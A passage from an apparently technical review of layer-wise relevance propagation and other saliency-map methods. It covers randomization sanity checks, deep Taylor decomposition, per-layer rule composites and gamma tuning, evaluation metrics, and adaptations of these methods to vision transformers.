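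An SSIM close to 1 is harder to explain. Suppose the trained lower layers respond to a zebra with an activation of 5, to an elephant with 4 and to the grass with 0. If the "zebra" neuron has weights of 1 and −0.5 for the two animals, their contributions are 5 and −2. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.8 change these to −1.5 and 3.2. The grass should be blank in both maps, as the reply argues, but the relevance should move from the zebra to the elephant. The argument from irrelevance explains why the parts of an image that the lower layers ignore stay blank, but not why relevance would stay where it was among the parts they detect.

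The experiments in the reply also differ from the failures they are meant to excuse. The VGG-16 maps came from a composite that passes on negative relevance, rather than from the z+ rule. The ResNet-34 map that hardly changed came from a network with one random convolution and an intact final layer. The original test replaces the final layer first, so there is no reason to expect the new logits to resemble the old ones. VGG-16 also has no skip connections to preserve them.

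The reply also doesn't address the evidence from changing the class. That evidence comes from trained networks, so it doesn't depend on how a half-random network ought to behave. The objection to SSIM also applies here, because noisy maps for two classes will look different too. But it can't explain why z+ maps for "zebra" and "elephant" both cover both animals. In both tests, the z+ map barely changes because the rule's product of matrices comes close to rank one.

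The argument about strong activations could make matters worse for LRP. If activation size largely determines where relevance goes, regardless of the weights above, it may also do so regardless of the class being explained. Trained weights can prevent this, since a class neuron can learn to give a strong activation a small or negative weight. But the LRP rule must then respond to that weight, and the z+ rule drops negative contributions.

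The two tests can also disagree because the blurring test, like the early region-removal tests, doesn't penalize a map for ignoring the class. LRP can be good at finding what the network detects in an image but poor at showing which of those features support a given answer.

### Revised tests

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), questioned whether the results depend on the images and the task. They built images that contain two objects and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. A good map should highlight only the object that decides the label, and it should differ from the map of an untrained network. The gradient and Guided Backprop both passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. However, networks trained for different tasks can differ in every layer, so Guided Backprop could have passed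 because it responds to the lower layers. That would be consistent with the finding that it ignores the higher ones.

Multiplying by the input can also make maps look alike whatever the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens because the multiplication carries the image's structure into the map. The problem affects the z-rule, which is gradient times input in a ReLU network. A black pixel with the value zero gets no relevance under any weights, so most of the map stays at zero for digits on a black background. Dropping the signs makes the maps look even more alike. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients fail the randomization test on absolute values but pass it on signed ones.

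*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to repair the randomization test. It develops two new versions of the test, which the group first presented in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Weber and Lapuschkin worked on both this repair and the reply by Binder and colleagues.

The Smooth version reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. For both the original and the randomized network, it adds random noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps. It also randomizes from the first layer upwards. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient-based maps from the randomized network much more similar to the originals, but barely affected the z+ rule and Guided Backprop. This confirms that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from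 about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging can remove doesn't account for most of the difference.

The Efficient version compares only the fully trained and fully random networks, and it measures each map's complexity instead of their similarity. It sorts the relevance values into bins and calculates the entropy $H$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is

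$$q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to give a less informative map with higher entropy, so they score a method by how much the entropy rises, and a higher score is better. Entropy doesn't depend on where the relevance lies. If 90% of the pixels fall into one histogram bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomizing the weights moves the relevant 10% from a zebra to an elephant, the entropy stays at 0.33 and the score is zero, even though the map now highlights a different animal.

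The two tests rank ten explanation methods very differently. The Efficient version ranks Guided Backprop above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. It also ranks random maps lower than the original test does, as it should, but in some settings it ranked the ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad slightly below them. No method did best on every network.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the images or weights and different results after large ones, and a perfect test would score 1. They report that the new versions generally do better. Averaging their results over four groups of explanation methods gives a more mixed picture:

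| Test | LeNet on digits and clothing | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.623 |
| Smooth | 0.614 | 0.635 |
| Efficient | 0.668 | 0.625 |

The Efficient version is clearly better on LeNet, a small network for 28 × 28 pixel images. On ImageNet the three tests are practically equal, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 for the individual results.

Both repairs also make it harder to detect the problem that Sixt and colleagues found. Once the first layer is random, every layer above it receives scrambled input, so even a map that ignores the upper layers will change. Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes/no check. Randomizing only the last layer is more informative, because it separates methods that use the class weights from methods that don't.

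The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes a new image classifier from the last layer down and compares the maps by rank and Pearson correlation. It treats low similarity as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model actually relies on. If the maps aren't mostly noise, low similarity does show that they depend on the weights, but such maps can still highlight the wrong regions.

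## Which rule belongs in which layer, and what can decide it?

Even in the early years, no single LRP rule suited every network. α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A composite adds more options because it can use a different rule in every layer. Randomization tests only help to reject settings that are insensitive to the weights. To choose among the rest, a user needs either a theory that singles out one rule or a measurement that ranks them.

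### A root point for every neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition is the best-known attempt at such a theory. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point $\tilde{x}$ by a linear formula. If the function is zero at that point, then

$$f(x) = \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{error},$$

and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. The point $\tilde{x}$ is called the root point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* illustrates it with a photograph of a building. A good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky left alone, so that only the building's pixels differ and receive relevance.

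Searching for such an image is slow on a large network and may fail, so the method expands each neuron's relevance separately, around a root point in that neuron's input space.

Take the neuron from the comparison of LRP rules, with inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, and a relevance of 1. Its output is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so any point $(t, t)$ can be the root point. The expansion then gives the inputs the relevance

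$$(R_1, R_2) = (3 - t,\; t - 2).$$

| Root point | Relevance of the inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −2) | z-rule |
| (1, 1) | (2, −1) | α2β1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | γ-rule, γ = 1 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 0) | z+ rule |
| (2.4, 2.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | Bounded-pixel rule, values from 0 to 4 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | w²-rule |

The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which amounts to choosing the root point nearest to the input. For this neuron, every division that conserves relevance corresponds to a root point on the line.

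The Deep Taylor paper narrows the choice with two requirements. The root point must be a possible input, which rules out negative activations after a ReLU, and no relevance may be negative. Every $t$ from 2 to 3 still meets both. The z+ rule comes from searching only along the segment on which inputs with negative weights stay fixed and the others shrink towards zero. If the bias isn't positive, this segment always contains a root point, and the resulting formula is simple. But the root point on this segment isn't always the nearest one. Here (2.5, 2.5) is also a possible input and is closer to (3, 2) than (2, 2) is.

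The ban on negative relevance has larger consequences because, as the paper acknowledges, it amounts to assuming that nothing in the image contradicts the decision. A photograph of a zebra and an elephant violates that assumption whichever of the two classes is being explained.

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above. The paper writes it as $R_j = a_j c_j$ and treats $c_j$ as a positive constant, on the grounds that it depends only weakly on the neuron's inputs. The constant then cancels from the formula for the shares. The paper also tests a more careful version that fits a small model to predict each neuron's relevance. On handwritten digits, the two versions gave maps of similar quality, but only the simpler one was practical for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Both networks have positive biases, which the theory doesn't allow, so the paper treats the biases as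 extra neurons that can absorb relevance.

The simpler version does select a rule, z+, for every layer except the first. That assignment gives "zebra" and "African elephant" nearly identical maps on VGG-16. The simpler version also excludes α2β1, which had worked well on CaffeNet.

### Linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for the source of this failure in the theory. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and its output is linear within each one. A first-order expansion is exact only if the image and the root point lie in the same region. Otherwise, the error is unbounded. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each may be tiny.

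Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time can't enlarge the area in which root points are valid, although it was supposed to make good root points easier to find. In the one-neuron example, the whole line of root points borders the neuron's active region, so there is no problem. In a larger network, moving from (3, 2) to (2, 2) could also switch neurons in later layers on or off, and the gradient at the root point would then belong to a different linear function.

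They then consider two ways of choosing root points. If the root points stay fixed when the image changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the image and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input, which is noisy, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable.

If the root points move with the image, the theory hardly constrains the result, because a user could justify any map by choosing how they move. Suppose a layer assigns the relevance $R(a) = a - \tilde{a}(a)$ to an input $a$. Expanding this relevance one layer further down requires its derivative, $1 - \tilde{a}'(a)$. Two users might both choose a root point of 2 for the activation 3, but one keeps it fixed and the other lets it move by 0.9 for every unit of change in $a$. Both assign the activation a relevance of 1, but their derivatives are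 1 and 0.1.

This objection concerns the general theory. The z+ rule itself is a fixed formula that cannot be adjusted to produce a chosen map. But if the theory can justify every map, it gives no reason to prefer the z+ rule. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players, in which four stated requirements allow only one division.

They also tested whether the usual rules choose root points in the same linear region as the input. Their network had three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points implied by the z-rule, the γ-rule, the w²-rule and the z+ rule, and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the input. A different gradient proves that the root point lies in another region. All four rules produced some root points in other regions. Some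 root points gave the same network output as the input, so the difference between the two points couldn't explain the score.

An untrained network of this size is enough to refute a guarantee, but it can't show how large the errors are on VGG-16. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function wouldn't fix the theory. It would remove the regions, but each further layer would add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how a long chain of these behaves.

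PatternAttribution makes the choice of root point less arbitrary by learning it from data. It subtracts the estimated signal from the input and uses the remainder as the root point. For the input (3, 2) and the pattern (1, 0), the root point is (2, 2). The data determine the direction of the step from the input to the root point, but the root point may still fall outside the network's linear region.

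### A reference for every rule

Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a different foundation in November 2026. They describe relevance as a flow through the network and look for the flow that conserves the class score and agrees best with a reference. The reference is a set of numbers from the forward pass that measure how much each input counts at each neuron. They measure disagreement by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical.

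Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, for any suitable reference, exactly one conserving flow has a relative entropy of zero. This flow is the z-rule if the reference is the signed contributions, and the z+ rule if it is the positive contributions alone. The αβ-rule also has its own reference. Since each rule has zero entropy relative to its own reference, the entropy can't rank them. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful map.

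The framework exposes a fault in the usual αβ-rule. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 has only positive contributions, 3 and 2. Software normally drops the missing negative term, so α2β1 passes down 1.2 and 0.8, which total twice what the neuron received. A neuron with only negative contributions passes down −1 times its relevance. The variant that Gibaru and Nyiri tested on VGG-16 corrects both cases by dividing the relevance among the contributions that exist.

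One new candidate rule sets the weights separately for each neuron. The share for positive contributions is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and the negative contributions receive the rest. If the neuron in the worked example were half as active as the most active neuron in its layer, its inputs would receive 0.5 each, even though the second one lowers the output. Another new method, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, searches over all connections at once for the flow that conserves relevance and is closest to the forward flow, instead of matching proportions neuron by neuron. On VGG-16, its maps follow the edges and textures that the lower layers detect.

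### Different rules for dense and convolutional layers

Composites came from practical experience. LRP's developers had noticed that relevance can lose its connection to the predicted class in fully connected layers, and they advised using few such layers. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (2019), by Montavon and colleagues, recommends the z-rule near the output, the ε-rule in the middle and the γ-rule nearer the input. Sixt and Landgraf object that the reasons given for this order are vague. They also point out that the overview advises asking users which kind of explanation they understand best.

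Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended a similar composite in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2020), with the z-rule or ε-rule in the dense layers and the αβ-rule (α1β0 or α2β1) in the convolutional layers. They found that its maps, unlike those of the z+ rule alone, change with the class being explained.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain class insensitivity shows why this helps. Signed shares multiplied the gap between two classes by 3 in each layer, and non-negative shares multiplied it by 0.3. After two signed layers, the classes have relevances of (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Two non-negative layers below turn these into (0.97, 0.03) and (0.16, 0.84). The large opposing amounts have gone, but the classes are still easy to tell apart. Non-negative shares in all four layers would have left a gap of only 0.008. With ten non-negative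 layers below the two signed ones, however, the gap would fall to about 0.00005, so a composite of this kind delays the convergence but does not prevent it.

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies the z+ rule when every layer uses it, but not when the convolutions use z+ and the dense layers above them use the z-rule. The derivation treats the factor $c_j$ as positive, and the z-rule can make a neuron's relevance negative.

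Sixt and colleagues traced the convergence through the layers of composites with α1β0 and α2β1. On VGG-16, random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers and began to align once the αβ-rule applied. Changing the class therefore mostly rescales whole regions of the heatmap, one for each position in the 7 × 7 grid below the dense layers.

That may be enough for a zebra standing beside an elephant, because the two animals occupy different parts of the grid. But much of the evidence for "zebra" and "horse" comes from the same animal. If the convolutions have fully converged, both maps will show the same mixture of stripes and outline at each position, with different strengths. A reader can't tell from such a map whether the stripes or the mane determined the prediction.

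On ResNet-50, relevance still converged across the whole image, so even the coarse differences in brightness fade.

Composites look better in the scores that Pahde and colleagues collected for their canonization study. The table shows how similar the maps for the original class and a random other class were after canonization, with lower scores being better.

| Network | z+ rule throughout | z+ rule, ε-rule in dense layers | α2β1, ε-rule in dense layers |
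|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The last three networks have a single dense layer, so changing the rule in one layer made a large difference. Noise probably isn't the main reason for the low similarity here, although noisy maps would also score low. The maps from the composite with the z+ rule were about as sensitive to small changes in the image as those from the z+ rule alone (0.21 and 0.18 on VGG-16, 0.15 and 0.14 on ResNet-18). The maps with α2β1 were more sensitive, at 0.34 and 0.26, so noise may account for more of their low similarity.

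The ResNet-18 result is compatible with the ResNet-50 finding. Sixt and colleagues measured whether differences fade as they move toward the input, while Pahde and colleagues measured what remained in the finished maps. If the dense layer produces large positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel, a difference can shrink a great deal and still be visible, as it does in the two-neuron network.

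### Two measures of the same box

Localization scores distinguish these methods much less clearly. Pahde and colleagues used two. The first is the share of relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box. The second is the fraction of the n most relevant pixels that lie inside the box, where n is the number of pixels in the box.

| Network | Share of relevance: z+ composite | Share of relevance: α2β1 composite | Top pixels: z+ composite | Top pixels: α2β1 composite |
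|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On three of the four networks, α2β1 scores better on the first measure and the z+ rule scores better on the second, although both measures use the same maps and boxes. The α2β1 maps are sparser, so a few very strong pixels on the object can raise the share while many weaker ones are ranked badly. Negative relevance may also contribute to the disagreement. If the software applies the published formula to signed relevance, negative values outside the box reduce the total and so increase the share inside. For example, with 8 units inside the box and 4 outside, the share is 0.67, and adding −2 units outside raises it to 0.8.

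Neither measure detects class insensitivity on VGG-16. When the z+ rule was used in every layer, the maps for different classes were identical to two decimal places, yet the rule scored 0.70 and 0.71, practically the same as the z+ composite.

### A search through 2,592 settings

Pahde and colleagues also searched systematically for good settings of the γ-rule. They used VGG-13 with batch normalization and divided its layers into four groups: the first three convolutions, the next four, the last three and the dense layers. Each group could have a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which makes 1,296 combinations. They tried each combination with and without canonization, or 2,592 settings in all.

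Only γ in the first three convolutions visibly affected how stable the maps were under small changes in the image. The similarity between maps for different classes depended mostly on γ in the dense layers. These results support the general design of a composite, which uses one rule near the pixels to control noise and another near the output to keep the map specific to its class.

A high γ in the first convolutions seemed to improve all the scores, but the best settings for faithfulness, localization and sparseness were all different and produced visibly different maps of the same photographs. Pahde and colleagues plotted the score for each value of γ in one group of layers, averaged over all settings of the other groups. These averages show which layers matter, but they can hide settings that work well only in combination.

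Canonization also changed which value of γ in the first convolutions gave the most faithful maps, so a user who tunes γ on the training version of a model may have to retune it for the deployed version.

Dividing the layers into four groups is coarse, but choosing a separate γ for each of VGG-13's thirteen weight layers from the same six values would give about 13 billion combinations. Pahde and colleagues suggest random search or evolutionary algorithms for larger searches, and EVO-LRP has since used an evolutionary algorithm. They also suggest searching for LRP settings that imitate a slower method, such as one based on Shapley values. Judging the chosen rules would then require knowing whether the slower method is right.

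### When the measure rewards the expected picture

A search for the best γ favours whichever settings score highest, even if they hide what the network uses. Suppose someone had tuned γ on the PASCAL VOC photographs to put as much relevance as possible inside the bounding boxes. The deep network used strips of blue sky as evidence of an aeroplane, and the tuning would favour settings that gave those strips less relevance. The maps would look and score better, but they would hide a shortcut that the network still used.

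Sixt and Landgraf describe a case in which a good localization score hid a serious failure. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tested explanation methods on the kind of question-answering network that Pahde and colleagues also used, and found that the z+ rule located the objects needed for each answer very well. They suggested that class insensitivity might become a problem only in much deeper networks.

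Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps for the right answer with maps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The maps changed with the question but looked the same for the right and the wrong answer. The network attaches an encoding of the question to its image features, so the question affects the activations that relevance later flows through. Objects that match the question produce strong activations and receive relevance, whichever answer the map is for.

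Pahde and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. One composite, which uses the z+ rule in all layers above the pixels, placed 86% of the relevance on the required objects, so anyone tuning for localization alone would have accepted it. But its maps for different answers had a similarity of 0.99.

Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness. In Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison on VGG-16, the two rules that ignored the class scored better. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the rule that sets its weights by each neuron's activation scored highest, even though it can give positive relevance to inputs that lower a neuron's output. This rule may locate the regions that matter to the network, but it can't show whether they count for or against the class.

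Stability is easier to measure and to explain. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, the z-rule's map on VGG-16 changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. They attribute this to ReLUs near their threshold. A neuron with inputs 3 and 3 and weights 1 and −1 has an output of zero and receives no relevance. If the first input rises to 3.001, the output becomes 0.001. With an outgoing weight of 1, the z-rule then assigns the inputs relevances of 3.001 and −3, while the z+ rule assigns them 0.001 and 0. The z-rule's two values nearly cancel, so the total relevance barely changes even though the map changes sharply. Max-pooling can cause sharp changes under every rule, because a tiny change can determine which of two nearly equal inputs is selected.

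This is a good reason to avoid the z-rule in layers close to the pixels, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are right, since even a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. The rules also left different shares of the class score on the biases, which don't correspond to any part of the image, so two maps can explain different fractions of the score without any visible sign of it.

Some conclusions hold under more than one rule. On 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body with both the z+ rule and the activation-based rule. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of one formula. But neither rule produces negative relevance on VGG-16, so both could miss the same things. A composite with signed relevance in the dense layers would be a stricter test.

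Tasks with a known answer avoid much of this circularity. On Mamalakis and colleagues' drawings of circular and square frames, a composite of the z-rule and the z+ rule clearly beat either rule alone. However, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet seemed to need different settings, so the best composite for a small network may not be the best for a fifty-layer one.

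## Do the same problems return in vision transformers?

A composite needs a rule for every layer, and a vision transformer (ViT) contains layers that none of the rules above cover. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which collects information from the patches, and passes all the tokens through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer and two fully connected layers, with one skip connection around the attention layer and another around the fully connected pair. The network then computes the class scores from the class token.

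Attention lets the tokens exchange information. Learned linear maps compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token. The output for token $j$ is a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(q_j \cdot k_{i'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. The softmax function on the right turns the match scores between queries and keys into attention weights that add up to 1. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different linear maps.

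### Products and changing denominators

In a convolution, only the activation $a_i$ in each contribution $a_i w_{ij}$ depends on the image, whereas in attention both the attention weight and the value it multiplies do. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. If the weight is treated as a constant, the z-rule assigns all the relevance to the value. If the value is treated as a constant, all the relevance goes to the attention weight. Doing both passes back a total relevance of 4 instead of 2. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proved that conservation generally fails at such products, and Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, showed that the total doubles.

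Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean $m$ of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{v + \delta}},$$

where $v$ is the variance and $\delta$ a tiny constant. A learned scale and shift follow. Engineers can merge batch normalization into a convolution because its constants are fixed, but layer normalization computes its mean and variance anew for every token of every image, so no fixed set of weights can replace it.

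Take a token with the values (3, 3, 1, 1). Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalized values are (1, 1, −1, −1). Let the first of these be the score to explain, and ignore $\delta$. Gradient times input then gives:

| Denominator | Relevance of the four inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the input | (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Held fixed | (2.25, −0.75, −0.25, −0.25) | 1 |

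The first sum is zero because doubling all four inputs leaves the output unchanged. If the score $f$ doesn't change when the whole input is scaled up or down, its slope in that direction is zero:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0 .$$

This sum is the total relevance under gradient times input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that with $\delta$ included, a fraction $\delta/(v+\delta)$ of the relevance remains. For a variance of $v = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about one millionth.

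Skip connections carry relevance around the normalization layers inside a ViT's blocks. But the ViT normalizes the tokens again before it computes the class scores, and no skip connection bypasses that layer. The total relevance therefore collapses at the start of the backward pass, although individual tokens can still have large positive or negative relevance.

### Three sets of rules

Chefer and colleagues pass relevance backwards through positive contributions only, and rescale it wherever two activations meet. Suppose the ordinary rule would give the two operands the totals $T_u$ and $T_v$, and the output has a total relevance of $T$. After rescaling, the first operand has

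$$\frac{|T_u|}{|T_u| + |T_v|}\, T .$$

At a product, both operands would have received $T$, so each now gets half. In the earlier skip connection example, where the paths carry 4 and −3, the shares are 4/7 and 3/7. This applies division by absolute value to whole operands instead of single neurons. It prevents relevance from exploding, but it also reverses every sign in an operand whose total is negative.

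Their final map doesn't show this relevance directly. In each block $b$, they multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then multiply the results for all the blocks:

$$C = \prod_b \left( I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+\right] \right).$$

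The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connections. The class token's row of $C$ gives one number per patch, and this 14 × 14 grid is enlarged to the size of the image. The map can't show evidence against the class, and its values don't add up to the score.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalization as constants, which in software means blocking the gradient at those two places and computing gradient times input. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the more recent method DAVE also holds both quantities fixed. Attention then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and all its relevance goes to the values, with none going to the queries and keys. The map therefore shows what each patch supplied but not why the network attended to it. If a patch of grass makes the network attend to the animal beside it, the grass receives no relevance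 for that effect.

Achtibat and colleagues wanted to explain the attention weights too. AttnLRP gives half the relevance of each product to either factor, which they derive both from a Taylor expansion and from Shapley values. For the softmax, they expand the function around the actual match scores $x_i$. With $s_i$ for the resulting attention weights and $R'_i$ for their relevance, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big).$$

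Match scores of 1.1 and 0 give attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first score receives 0.27 and the second receives 0. A bias term absorbs the other 0.73. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because softmax assigns equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.

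Adding the same number to both scores changes this explanation but not the attention weights. With scores of 2.1 and 1, the rule gives 0.52 and −0.25. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues used their input-shift test to show the same weakness in methods that multiply by the input.

| Method | Softmax | Attention weight times value | Denominator of layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | Relevance passes unchanged | Half to each, by rescaling | Relevance passes unchanged |
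| Ali and colleagues | No relevance | All to the value | Held fixed |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Taylor expansion with a bias | Half to each | Relevance passes unchanged |

The two entries in the last column amount to the same treatment of the division, so the main disagreement is about attention.

The fully connected layers also need special handling because they use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. At an input of 1, gradient times input multiplies the relevance by about 1.29, while AttnLRP passes it on unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had no rule for this activation function.

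Another omission is the positional encoding, which gives the network each patch's location. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers ignore it and therefore violate conservation.

### How much did the rules help on photographs?

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on ViT-B with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the relevance maps with object masks for 4,276 images. Rollout, one of the methods in the table, multiplies the attention weights across all blocks and uses no information about the class.

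| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the object mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 64.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7% |

With plain LRP, removing the most relevant pixels first had almost the same effect as removing the least relevant first, so its ranking was almost useless. Chefer and colleagues also found that its maps stayed approximately the same when they explained another class. Class insensitivity therefore returned in an architecture with neither max-pooling nor ReLUs, the two components Gu and colleagues had blamed for it.

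The new method's lead over rollout is much smaller, so the masking test again gives little evidence of class sensitivity. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved the first score only from 17.0 to 16.0, though the two classes are the same whenever the network is right. Photographs containing two objects provide better evidence, because the method produced clearly different maps for the two objects, but the paper shows only a few of these photographs.

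The evidence that Ali and colleagues' rules work on images was initially weak. Their only image test used handwritten digits, divided into small patches for a graph transformer. They added the most relevant patches first and measured the area under the curve for the correct class. Their rules scored 0.948, compared with 0.942 for gradient times input. On sentences from film reviews, the gap was about ten times as large, at 0.908 compared with 0.847.

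Achtibat and colleagues later tested both sets of rules on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They replaced pixels with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two logit curves, where a larger area is better. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding many combinations of image regions. Gradient-weighted rollout is a successor to the method of Chefer and colleagues.

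| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Attention weights fixed, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Attention weights fixed, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the γ-rule in the convolutional and fully connected layers outside attention. On ViT-B-16, this raises the score by 3.53, while AttnLRP's rules for attention add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is minimal on standard vision transformers and recommend skipping the softmax there if speed matters. They report larger gains on language models, whose layers contain more products of activations.

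Their γ-rule differs slightly from the earlier one. It strengthens the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output, so the denominator can't reach zero as it did in the ResNet example with contributions of 2 and −2.5. But γ still needs tuning. They chose 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for fully connected layers by searching for the most faithful maps, and warn that other models may need other values. So the noise problem that led to composites in convolutional networks also occurs in vision transformers, and the remedy is much the same.

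### A test by competitors

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, ranked the methods very differently. They deleted the parts each method rated most influential in 1,000 images from each of four datasets and measured how far ViT-B's accuracy fell, so higher scores are better. On ImageNet, random deletion scored 26.5, the rules of Ali and colleagues 33.3, AttnLRP 38.5, raw attention weights 44.6 and gradient-weighted attention 58.2. AttnLRP also did worse than gradient-weighted attention on the other three datasets, which included X-rays and photographs of pets.

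In the AttnLRP paper, the same gradient-weighted method had scored less than half as well as AttnLRP. One test measures the change in the logit and the other the change in accuracy, and only the first also removes the least relevant pixels. The γ setting could matter even more, because fixed attention weights with the ε-rule had scored slightly below gradient-weighted rollout on ViT-B-16. Neither paper isolates the cause, so the ranking of these methods on a standard ViT is still uncertain.

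Mehri and colleagues tested their own method, LibraGrad, which treats the attention weights, the denominator of layer normalization and the gating factor of the GELU as constants, much like the rules of Ali and colleagues. LibraGrad raised the ImageNet score of gradient times input only from 34.4 to 38.6, but it raised the score of FullGrad+, which adds up the relevance from every layer and includes the biases, from 44.2 to 63.1.

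Both methods use the same corrected backward pass, but one scores far higher than the other, so the correction evidently isn't enough to produce a map that does well on this test. On the X-rays, it lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6, although the paper calls the improvement universal.

### Four kinds of operation

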